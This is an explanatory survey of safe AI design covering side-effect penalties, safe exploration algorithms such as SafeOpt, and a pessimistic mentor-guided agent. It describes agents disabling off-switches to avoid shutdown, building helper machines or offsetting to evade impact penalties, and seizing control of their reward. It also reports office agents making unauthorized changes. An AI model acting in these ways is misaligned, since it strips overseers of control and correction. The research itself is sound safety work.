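Suppose a robot knows a safe route that takes 20 minutes. A route over a carpet takes 5, and a route through a closed door takes 8. The robot may ask the user whether one of these two shorter routes is allowed. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user forbids the carpet but would have allowed the door, which makes the trip 12 minutes longer than necessary. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user forbids the door but would have allowed the carpet, which makes the trip 15 minutes longer. The robot should ask about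 the carpet because the worst case is then a smaller delay.

The robot never needs to ask about many of the unknown features. Zhang and colleagues give an example with one carpet, three boxes and three doors, one of which is already open. Whatever the robot learns about the other features, there is one box it would never benefit from moving and one closed door it would never benefit from opening. They also ran 1,500 trials on a six-by-six grid with ten randomly placed carpets. Their algorithm found the question with the least possible regret, while a faster greedy method did worse by comparison as questions grew longer.

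The agent needs a complete model of its world, a list of features that includes everything the user might mind, and a safe policy to start with. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* drops the last requirement. Its robot may start with no known safe route, and it asks as few questions as it can, on average, to find one or prove that none exists.

### How agents game the baseline

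An agent using an impact measure has no user to ask which side effects matter, so its behavior depends heavily on the measure's baseline, the state against which impact is measured. Krakovna and colleagues built small gridworlds to show how each choice of baseline can go wrong.

The simplest baseline is the agent's starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt, blocking a change that had nothing to do with their task. On a scale from 0 for the unwanted behavior to 1 for the best possible behavior, these agents scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

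Comparing the world with what would have happened if the agent had never acted solves this problem, because the person would have eaten the sushi anyway. But this comparison creates another problem in a second gridworld, where the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Several versions of the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which researchers call offsetting.

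Turner and colleagues fixed this problem with the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent then receives one penalty for rescuing the vase and has no reason to undo the rescue. The AUP formula above uses this baseline.

But a one-step comparison misses delayed effects. Suppose an agent will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, and one auxiliary goal gives a point for every step the agent stays on. With later points discounted by 0.996 per step, staying on forever is worth 250 points. If the agent waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting is worth 249. Disabling the switch now therefore incurs a penalty of only 1 before scaling, even though staying on is worth about 250 points more than shutting down.

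An agent could exploit the same gap by building a helper. Suppose an agent is rewarded for clearing land, and its auxiliary goals depend on the trees there. If it builds a machine to fell the trees, its ability to achieve those goals barely changes at first, because it could still save the trees by switching the machine off on its next move. The agent then does nothing, which is never penalized, while the machine clears the land.

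To catch delayed effects, Turner and colleagues let both futures run for several idle steps before comparing them. By then the trees are down in one future and standing in the other. In their tests, they made the comparison at step 9, so it would miss the effect of a machine with a ten-step timer. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this cutoff by adding up the differences over all later steps, giving less weight to more distant ones.

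A cleverer helper could still do great damage while keeping the agent's measured abilities constant, for instance by fencing off just enough trees for the agent's auxiliary goals. A designer could count the helper's abilities as the agent's own, but would then need a definition of "helper" that covers machines, employees and copies of the agent's code.

Turner and colleagues tested AUP and several variants in five gridworlds, where a check mark means the best possible outcome:

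| | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, one-step comparison | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ |
| AUP, decreases only | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ |

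In the first two worlds, the agent should avoid wedging a crate in a corner and bumping into a person. In the last, it should not interfere with a moving pallet that it did not set in motion.

The "decreases only" row shows why AUP penalizes gains as well as losses. Avoiding shutdown makes the agent better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone lets it disable the switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage improvements that people would welcome.

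### From gridworlds to SafeLife

Gridworlds have a few dozen states, and relative reachability needs a value for every pair of them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and the side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs other patterns, which are made of green cells. Agents without a penalty did well on the task but caused large side effects.

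Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, trained AUP agents there with a single auxiliary goal. They got the goal from a small neural network that compresses what the agent sees into one number. This is how AUP compared with PPO, a standard training algorithm, without a penalty:

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
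| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns, with cells appearing at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | Same |

AUP was tuned only on the first task, which may be why it reduced side effects most there. The agents were scored on the same levels they had trained on. In a separate check with more levels, side effects tended to rise, though AUP still beat PPO.

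### When doing nothing scores best

With the stepwise baseline, doing nothing incurs no penalty, so a large enough penalty weight $\lambda$ stops the agent from acting. In Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ended the episode, after which the agent could not pursue any auxiliary goal. The penalty for finishing was therefore exactly $\lambda$, against a reward of 1, and no agent with $\lambda$ above 1 ever finished. In SafeLife, where the usual weight was 0.1, agents became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely as the weight rose further.

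Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give the exact threshold for a similar penalty. Let $U(a)$ be the agent's own score for an action, $a_0$ the baseline action and $\Delta(a)$ the penalty before weighting. The agent always picks the baseline once

$$\lambda\;\ge\;\max_{a\ne a_0}\frac{U(a)-U(a_0)}{\Delta(a)}$$

If one action gains 6 points with a penalty of 2, and another gains 4 with a penalty of 0.5, the agent stops acting when the penalty weight reaches 8. As the weight rises, the last action the agent gives up is the one with the most gain per unit of penalty.

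Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. Overman and Bayati adjust it automatically while the agent works:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm at step $t$, $\alpha$ is the rate of harm the designer will accept and $\eta$ is the size of the adjustment. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\eta=0.1$, a violation that counts as 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a clean step lowers it by 0.005. It takes 19 clean steps to cancel one violation, which is how the rate settles near one in 20.

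They tried this with language models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with labels for unethical choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the available actions by how useful they were. Five copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored them for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust, and the penalty was the total difference between an action's scores and those of the least unethical action. These are averages over ten runs of one game:

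| | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the least unethical action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rewards varied a lot between runs, so the 1.5-point gap between the last two rows means little. The method also stayed close to its targets in a test on software tasks.

This method uses AUP's formula but is not neutral as AUP is, because designers chose overseers that look for particular wrongs. It also needs a baseline action that is always safe and someone to report each violation. Overman and Bayati say it is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. An agent that starts with a weight of 0 becomes cautious only after it has done some harm.

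### Side effects in office work

Language-model agents that handle email and calendars now cause everyday side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models, all older than the leading models of late 2026, on 201 office tasks. Each task came with a list of changes the user had authorized, and any other change counted as a side effect. Zhang and colleagues' agent similarly treats unknown features as forbidden.

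The models reached the goal in 89.2% of runs and made an unauthorized change in 15.2%. Among the runs that reached the goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The models did worst on ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward Alice's email when Alice had sent two with the same subject. They had instructions to ask in such cases, but acted without asking in 38.8% of them. On the other tasks, the rate of unauthorized changes was 8.4%.

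Not all of these changes did harm, because the test checked whether a change was permitted, not whether it caused damage. About half were visible outside the user's organization, such as an email to a customer.

In a smaller test with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation before making changes cut side effects by 52% to 71% but also lowered the share of goals reached by 13 to 17 percentage points. Training a model to ask is also difficult. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), none of the trained variants learned to ask when a request named an ambiguous contact. The paper also describes POLAR, a guard outside the model that blocks hard-to-reverse actions, applying the reachability idea to software tools.

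### Can a neutral measure be both safe and useful?

michaelcohen posted about an agent meant to avoid unprecedented events without anyone listing them. Rohin Shah commented that the critiques of impact measures apply to this agent too. In Shah's view, it is unclear whether any method that ignores human values can be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other kinds of AI.

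The size of a change is a poor guide to how much people mind it. Suppose deleting a family's only photographs has a measured impact of 0.01, and building a hospital has an impact of 0.5. If deleting the photographs would earn the agent 1 point of reward, the weight on the impact penalty must exceed 100 to prevent it. At that weight, the agent won't build the hospital unless the reward is more than 50 points. A weight low enough to permit the hospital for a smaller reward would also permit the deletion.

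Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback which states matter most. That would help with the photographs, but the measure would no longer be neutral, and it would be only as good as the feedback. They call avoiding the failures in their gridworlds "a bare minimum" and don't claim their penalty is a complete solution.

Turner and colleagues aim to keep later corrections possible, which is easier than preventing all harm. An agent could lose the photographs and still leave its designers able to fix its reward. But this defense works best for modest tasks. Large projects change what many people can do, often permanently, and a neutral penalty discourages good and bad ones alike. Designers can avoid this problem where they can measure the danger directly, as with a robot's speed or a machine's temperature.

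## Exploring only where a confidence bound says it is safe

Designers who can measure a danger directly can set a limit on it and let the agent do anything within that limit. But an agent that tunes a machine has to try new settings to find better ones, and it can't know beforehand which of them would cross the limit. Offline agents avoid this by never experimenting, while safe exploration algorithms try only settings whose worst plausible result is acceptable.

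The best-known of them is SafeOpt, which Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. One of their applications was electrical stimulation for rats with spinal cord injuries. A good arrangement of electrodes produces a strong response in the leg muscles, while a bad one can cause pain and set back recovery. In general, the algorithm has to find a setting $x$ that gives a high value of an unknown function $f(x)$, and every setting it tries must satisfy $f(x)\ge h$, where $h$ is the safety limit.

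### How the safe set grows

SafeOpt needs at least one setting that the designer already knows is safe. It models $f$ with a Gaussian process, which gives each setting a prediction $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that grows with distance from past measurements. It then repeats four steps:

1. It computes a lower bound $\ell(x)=\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)=\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$ for every setting. The number $\beta$ sets the width of the error bars.
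2. It adds a new setting $x'$ to the safe set if some safe setting $x$ satisfies $\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$. Here $L$ is a slope limit, the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance.
3. Within the safe set, it lists the settings that might be the best and the settings that might enlarge the set. A setting might enlarge the set if a result as high as its upper bound would make a new setting qualify.
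4. It measures the listed setting with the widest error bars and updates the model.

SafeOpt therefore uses lower bounds to determine which settings it may try and upper bounds to judge which of those are worth trying. This optimism is reasonable because every setting in the safe set should be harmless to try. Sui and colleagues also tested a simpler rule that always tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. It sometimes got stuck because it skipped mediocre settings at the edge of the safe set that would have led to better ones.

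### A dip that SafeOpt can't cross

For example, an engineer might be tuning a machine with a dial that runs from 0 to 20. The machine's performance score must never fall below 10, and the score can't change by more than 2 points per unit of the dial. Each measurement is accurate to within 1 point, and the engineer knows that setting 3 is safe.

| Setting measured | Score | Lower bound | Distance it makes safe | Safe set |
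|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 16 | 3 | 0 to 6 |
| 6 | 19 | 18 | 4 | 0 to 10 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 0 | 0 to 10 |

At setting 3, the lower bound on the score is 6 points above the limit. The score can fall by at most 2 points per unit, so every setting within 3 units is safe. Setting 6 is worth trying next because its score could be anywhere from 10 to 24. The result at setting 6 extends the safe set to setting 10, but the score at setting 10 is so close to the limit that the set stops growing.

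Suppose the true score dips to 9 at setting 11.5 and then climbs to 25 at setting 20. More measurements at setting 10 would shrink the error bars and let the algorithm explore slightly further, but never past the point where the true score drops below 10. It will choose a setting near 6 and cannot learn that 20 is better. A person who turned the dial straight to 20 would have been lucky to find that it was both safe and the best setting.

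### What the guarantee covers

Sui and colleagues define the reachable region as everything an algorithm could add to the safe set if it knew $f$ to within an error of $\varepsilon$ at every setting in the set, and repeated the process until nothing new qualified. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt has both of these properties:

- Every setting it ever tries satisfies $f(x)\ge h$.
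- After enough measurements, the setting it recommends is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in the reachable region.

The failure probability $\delta$ covers the entire run, not each measurement separately. The number of measurements that suffices grows at least in proportion to the number of reachable settings and to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- **A correct smoothness bound.** Besides the slope limit $L$, SafeOpt needs a number $B$ that limits the function's norm, a measure of how large and how wiggly $f$ is by the standards of the Gaussian process. The uncertainty set contains every function within this limit that fits the data. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016), which extends SafeOpt to several safety limits at once, notes that an adversary could choose $f$ and the error bars would still hold, provided its norm is at most $B$.
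- **A correct noise model.** Measurement errors must be bounded or, in later versions, at least have tails no heavier than a bell curve's.
- **A safe start.** If no setting is known to be safe, the algorithm can't begin.

When no new setting qualifies, SafeOpt keeps the machine running at one it already counts as safe. That leaves it much better off than an agent whose every option looks dangerous.

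On recorded data from 351 stimulations of the injured rats, an ordinary optimistic algorithm soon chose unsafe electrode arrangements, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable region.

### Guessed error bars

The error bars that the proof requires can be enormous. Sui and colleagues' formula, written in terms of the $\beta$ above, is

$$\beta_t=\sqrt{2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta)}$$

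where $\gamma_t$ measures how much $t$ measurements can reveal about the function. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma_t=1$, the error bars after 20 measurements extend more than 360 standard deviations in each direction. With error bars that wide, almost nothing new would ever qualify as safe.

In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) review 110 studies that used Bayesian optimization to tune real hardware. Safe versions of the method have tuned quadrotors, rotating drives and legged robots. Most practical applications set $\beta$ to a small constant such as 2 or 3, which often voids the guarantee, though Stenger and colleagues say it can still produce usefully cautious behavior. They also cite a team that reported safety violations caused by the wrong settings in its Gaussian process.

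With $\beta=2$ and errors that follow a bell curve, the true value at any given setting has about a 2.3% chance of being below its lower bound. If an algorithm made 20 independent tries at settings whose lower bounds just cleared the limit, its chance of at least one violation would be about 37%.

In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) measured how often the error bars fail to contain the true function. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 noisy datasets from each. With $\beta=2$, the true function went outside the error bars at one or more points in an average of 27% of datasets, and the rate varied greatly between functions.

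They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each function. They compared the guess with a newer, tighter formula for $\beta$ that keeps the guarantee, and tried that formula with several values of $B$. Performance is how far the recommended setting ends up above the safety limit, as a share of the best possible:

| Error bars | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation | Violations on the worst function | Performance |
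|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta=2$ | 1.9% | 4.0% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| $B=2.5$ (too small) | 3.2% | 0.9% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| $B=10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| $B=20$ (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The popular guess looks tolerable on average but fails badly on one function, and a user can't tell whether a new machine resembles that function. The correct bound prevented every violation, but it kept almost a third of the runs from exploring at all. In the newer formula, $\beta$ is always at least $B$, so a function with a norm of 10 needs error bars of at least 10 standard deviations, five times the popular guess. Doubling $B$ for extra safety kept more than two-thirds of the runs from exploring.

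Fiedler and colleagues point out that if a single violation is unacceptable, users can't find a $\beta$ that works by trial and error.

### Limits that an engineer can know

Choosing $B$ is hard because it has no everyday meaning. An engineer may know how quickly a motor heats up as its current rises, but not the norm of the heating function. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently derive a bound on the norm from typical engineering knowledge, so algorithms of this type can't ensure safety in practice while they depend on such a bound.

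Fiedler and colleagues' alternative, LoSBO, takes the norm out of the safety rule. If a measurement at $x$ gives $y$, and measurement errors never exceed $E$, then $x'$ is safe whenever

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge h$$

The dial example used this reasoning, with $E=1$. The Gaussian process still chooses which safe setting to try next, but a bad model can only waste measurements. LoSBO is certain to avoid violations if $L$ and $E$ are correct. In the same tests, it had no violations, failed to start in 0.018% of runs and reached a performance of 90.9%.

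In those tests, Fiedler and colleagues calculated each slope limit from the true function and added 10%. This gave LoSBO an advantage it would not have on a real machine, where the true function is unknown. A slope limit that is too low can still lead to harm, and measuring the slope first would require experiments that must be safe too. There is also no proof that LoSBO explores well.

Other researchers keep the norm but estimate it from data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds a proof of safety for an algorithm that deliberately overestimates the norm. Such estimates need their own assumptions, because measurements inside the safe set alone can't rule out a sudden drop just outside it.

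The assumed noise model can also be wrong. In *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) note that most algorithms assume noise that is equally large at every setting and rarely extreme, which is false in many applications. Their algorithm handles heavy-tailed noise that varies between settings, and they used it to tune a simulated robot arm.

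Recent work still needs a safe starting point. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) uses a new kind of error bar, but its proof still begins from a set of safe settings. This requirement is often reasonable for a machine that already works. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015), for example, starts from an existing controller that flies safely. *Autonomous Reliability Qualification of Ga2O3-based diode sensors via Safe Active Learning* (2026) applies the approach to automated testing, where too harsh a test would permanently degrade the sensor.

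### Places an agent can't return from

SafeOpt assumes that the agent can jump to any setting and back. A robot moving through the world can't, and it may enter a place that is safe in itself but has no safe way out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) add this concern in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*. Their agent enters a new state only if it meets three conditions:

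- The lower bound on its safety clears the limit.
- The agent can reach it from states it already accepts.
- From there, the agent can get back to those states by a route that is also safe.

Relative reachability, the impact measure from the previous section, penalizes the agent for losing access to states. The return rule instead forbids the agent from entering any state it can't be confident of returning from.

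The algorithm was tested on a simulated rover with real elevation data for a 120-by-70-meter patch of Mars. The rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the limit was set at a cautious 25 degrees, or a rise of about 47 centimeters per meter. One corner of the map had a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

In 525 rounds of measurement, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. Without the return rule, it soon got stuck in a place with no safe path to its next target. With the return rule but no safety limit, it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. A version that didn't favor measurements likely to enlarge the safe set stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

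The proof shows that all of this holds with high probability, but only with the larger error bars used in the theory. In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, because error bars large enough to guarantee safety over many steps make the rover very conservative. They therefore aimed for safety at each step, not over the whole trip. They also tuned the terrain model to get both safety and good exploration, and the rover always moved exactly as commanded.

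### Staying where the controller can recover

A self-driving car or a balancing robot is always moving, so its safety depends on whether its controller can bring it back under control. In control theory, the region of attraction is the set of states from which a controller will always return the system to its goal. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues let an agent explore only inside a cautious estimate of this region.

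The method uses a Lyapunov function $v$, which is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else. The energy of a swinging pendulum is a typical example. If every step lowers $v$, the system must eventually settle at the goal, like a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Because the agent's model of how the system moves is uncertain, a state passes only if the upper bound on $v$ after the next step is below the current $v$. If $v$ is 5 now and the model predicts $4.2\pm0.5$, the state passes because the upper bound is 4.7. A prediction of $4.2\pm1$ fails because the upper bound is 5.2. The estimated safe region is the largest set of states with $v$ below some threshold in which every state passes, and it can grow as measurements shrink the error bars.

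Berkenkamp and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum that had to stay upright. The initial controller came from a model that underestimated the pendulum's mass and ignored friction, so it worked only near the upright position. The agent improved the controller and enlarged the safe region over 50 measurements, and the pendulum never fell. Here too they set $\beta$ to 2 because the theoretical error bars were too conservative. The method also needs a suitable Lyapunov function and must check a grid of states, which becomes impractical for systems with many moving parts.

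### Penalties that adjust to the harm done

Some limits apply to a total over time, such as wear on a robot's joints, rather than to each state. Ma, Bastani and colleagues (2021) deal with this kind in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, CAP, learns a model of its environment and plans inside it. Because the model may underestimate costs, CAP adds a penalty $u(s,a)$ for uncertainty to the cost $c(s,a)$ of each action, and accepts a plan only if the inflated total stays within the limit $C$:

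$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+\kappa\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big]\le C$$

Ma and colleagues proved that a large enough penalty keeps every policy within the limit throughout training, with high probability. But they admit that such a penalty can be so large that no policy meets the limit once it is added. Suppose an agent has tried every action 100 times in each state of a world with 64 states and four actions, and $\gamma=0.9$. If the guarantee is allowed a 5% chance of failure, the theoretical penalty can be about 8 per step, even though the real cost of a step is at most 1.

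CAP therefore adjusts the penalty's weight $\kappa$ after each round of experience, raising it when the agent's real cost exceeds $C$ and lowering it when the cost is below $C$. Overman and Bayati later used the same kind of rule for side effects. CAP's safety proof covers the theoretical penalty, not the adjusted one.

In 100 random gridworlds, CAP had no violations in training and came close to the best possible reward, while agents with fixed weights had violations and mostly earned lower rewards. In a simulation of a running robot with a speed limit, CAP broke the limit in an average of 1.7 of 100 training episodes. FOCOPS, a leading algorithm that learns without a model, took 1,000 episodes to reach a similar reward and broke the limit in about 203 of them. None of the constrained algorithms compared with CAP broke the limit in their first 100 episodes, but only because their robots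 hadn't yet learned to run fast.

A racing game was much harder for CAP. The car saw only images of the track and was allowed no skids, yet CAP violated that limit in about 93 of 200 episodes. The car had no safe region to start from, so it could learn what causes a skid only by skidding. Where even one violation would do too much harm, the agent has to learn which actions are safe some other way, for example from a human.

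## The pessimistic agent with a mentor

A car that can learn what causes a skid only by skidding needs help from someone who already drives safely. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed an agent that gets this kind of help from a mentor, who can be a person or any policy that people already trust. At every step, the agent either acts or lets the mentor act for it. They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause a given disaster, even if nobody has defined that disaster for it.

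### How the agent chooses

A world-model gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action. These probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far, so the theory applies even if no situation ever recurs. The agent starts with a countable, possibly infinite list of world-models and a prior probability for each model, which it updates by Bayes' rule.

At each step, the agent takes the most probable model, then the next, until the models it has taken cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. Call this set $\mathcal{M}^\beta$. The agent's own policy is the one that does best in the worst of these worlds:

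$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_\nu(\pi)$$

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values are on the same scale. Suppose the agent has three world-models and two plans:

| | Model 1 (80%) | Model 2 (17%) | Model 3 (3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New plan | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Usual plan | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

With $\beta=0.75$, the agent keeps only model 1 and chooses the new plan. With $\beta=0.95$, it also keeps model 2 and chooses the usual plan, which is worth at least 0.5. With $\beta=0.98$, it keeps all three models. Both plans are then worth 0 in the worst case, so it lets the mentor act.

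The agent also asks at other times, because otherwise it might never learn what the mentor knows. It keeps a second list of models, which describe how the mentor might behave, and follows these steps:

1. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their current probabilities.
2. It works out $X$, the value of that mentor's policy in that world.
3. It draws a positive random number $Z$, for example anywhere between 0 and 2.
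4. It lets the mentor act if $X>Y+Z$, where $Y$ is the worst-case value of its own policy.

If $Y$ is 0.5, the agent asks 10% of the time when $X$ is 0.7 and 20% of the time when $X$ is 0.9. The rule favors the mentor, because the agent judges its own policy by the worst case but the mentor's by a random draw.

### As good as the mentor, eventually

Cohen and Hutter proved that, in the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's and the probability that the agent asks the mentor falls to zero. Both results hold with probability 1 if the true world and the mentor's true policy are on the agent's lists and real rewards never fall below some small positive number.

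To see why, suppose the mentor's policy stayed better by a fixed margin. The true models always keep some probability, so the agent would keep drawing them, handing control to the mentor, and seeing what the mentor's actions led to. Its leading world-models would come to predict those results accurately, and the worst-case value of the mentor's policy would rise to its true value. The agent would then choose that policy or a better one, so the margin can't last. The full proof extends this argument further and further into the future, until discounting makes the remaining rewards negligible.

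The theorem allows an agent that never completely stops asking its mentor. For example, the agent could ask with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, which gives about 14 questions in the first million steps and 21 in the first billion. Rohin Shah writes in his summary of the work that the agent asks only finitely many times, which is a stronger claim than the theorem supports.

### The theorem on respecting precedent

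The safety theorem is about events, where an event is any set of histories that end with an action. Cohen's example is the set of all such histories in which "everyone is probably about to be dead". Slow disasters can count too, because taking an action that will probably lead to one is itself an event.

Let $\mu$ be the true world and $w(\mu)$ its prior probability. For any event $E$, imagine a second world, $\mu_E$, which is identical to the true one until $E$ happens and pays a reward of 0 forever afterwards. Let $c_E$ be the prior probability of $\mu_E$ divided by that of $\mu$. The theorem states that

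$$P(\text{the agent never causes }E\text{ for the first time})\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

The proof goes as follows:

1. The imagined world is on the agent's list. A program can produce it by running the true world, checking for $E$ after every action, and setting all rewards to 0 once $E$ has happened. The list must therefore allow enough computing time and memory for that check.
2. Until $E$ happens, both worlds make the same predictions. No evidence can change their relative probability, so $\mu_E$ always has $c_E$ times the probability of $\mu$.
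3. If the probability of $\mu_E$ is greater than $1-\beta$, the agent must include it in $\mathcal{M}^\beta$, because the other models can't cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief without it.
4. Any plan that starts by causing $E$ then has a worst-case value of 0. If another plan is worth more than 0, the agent prefers it. If none is, the mentor acts.
5. The agent can therefore cause $E$ only if misleading evidence makes the true world look very improbable. This is unlikely. The chance that the true world's probability ever falls to $1/k$ of its starting value is at most $1/k$.

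Suppose the agent starts with a belief of 0.01 in the true world and describing $E$ takes 20 bits, so $c_E=2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The chance that the belief ever falls to 0.0001 is at most 1%. If it never does, the imagined world always has a probability of more than $0.0001\times2^{-20}$, or about $10^{-10}$. For a failure chance of 1%, $1-\beta$ must therefore be about $10^{-10}$, so the agent has to consider the worst case over 99.99999999% of its belief.

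This 1% covers every event with a $c_E$ of at least $2^{-20}$, because the agent can cause any of them only if its belief in the true world falls that far. A designer needs to know only how complex the worst events might be, not what they are. But each extra bit of complexity halves the acceptable $1-\beta$.

Cohen and Hutter point out that the agent could first raise its belief in the true world by watching the mentor for a long time. In the example, this would at best allow a $1-\beta$ of about $10^{-8}$. Watching longer couldn't improve on that, because the agent can't tell the imagined world from the true one using a record without $E$.

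Hypotheses that fit the past but whose predictions change at a new event make the pessimistic agent safer, because it assumes the worst case instead of averaging over hypotheses. The same kind of hypothesis makes ordinary imitators unsafe to optimize against.

The mentor can extend what the agent is willing to do. If the mentor causes $E$ and the reward stays positive, the agent learns that it isn't in $\mu_E$. For example, no action can prevent the agent from reaching step 10 million, which is a new event. If the agent takes seriously a world that stops giving reward at that step, every plan will look worthless when the step arrives. The mentor then acts, the reward comes as usual, and the agent can continue.

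The theorem applies to beneficial unprecedented events as well as disasters. For example, if curing a disease for the first time were a simple enough event, the agent would leave the crucial step to the mentor.

### Why the agent leaves its reward alone

Cohen's thesis argues that, under several assumptions, sufficiently advanced reinforcement learners would have an incentive to take control of their own reward, with catastrophic results. Suppose an operator in Oxford types in the agent's reward on a keyboard. The agent can't tell from experience whether the world pays for satisfying the operator or for certain keys being pressed, because until now the two have always gone together. It might judge its options like this:

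| | Pays for satisfaction (10%) | Pays for keystrokes (90%) | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Seize the keyboard | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that maximizes expected reward seizes the keyboard. It might also do so to learn which world it is in. An agent with $\beta$ above 0.9 keeps both models and does its ordinary work.

The precedent theorem makes this argument more formal. If nobody has tampered with the reward before, the first act of tampering is a new event, and the agent must consider a world where it gets no reward afterwards. Tampering is then worthless, even as a step toward another goal. Cohen thinks a much lower $\beta$ would be enough in practice, because the agent need only take seriously one ordinary model in which people dislike tampering. Cohen and Hutter call this reasoning informal, and write that people should demand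 more rigor from reassuring arguments than from worrying ones.

### The coin-flipping mentor

An agent need not simply copy its mentor, even when $\beta$ is very close to 1. Cohen and Hutter give an example in which the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads pays 1 and tails pays 0.5, so the mentor earns 0.75 on average. Whatever the value of $\beta$, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

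This improves performance, since heads is better. But suppose an observer starts out undecided between a fair coin and one slightly biased toward heads. If the mentor made every choice, the observer would have at most about a 1% chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the bias. When the agent makes most of the choices, the observer is certain to become that sure eventually, as long as the bias under consideration is small enough.

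This doesn't contradict the precedent theorem. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent probably won't make the choice that finally convinces the observer, so the mentor must usually make it. The agent moves the world close to the event, and the mentor completes it with an innocent flip. The theorem therefore protects people from a catastrophe only if the mentor is safe even in situations the agent has brought about. A careful person might never cause a power failure in a normal week, but might cause one by flipping a familiar switch after an agent has rearranged the wiring.

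Mentors can also make ordinary mistakes, which don't count as failures by the agent under the theorem. However, Cohen and Hutter's mentor only has to act sensibly when asked, and doesn't have to recognize danger. Many other designs rely on a person to step in when an agent is about to do something harmful, and that person may not understand a complicated plan well enough to object.

### Safe enough and useful enough

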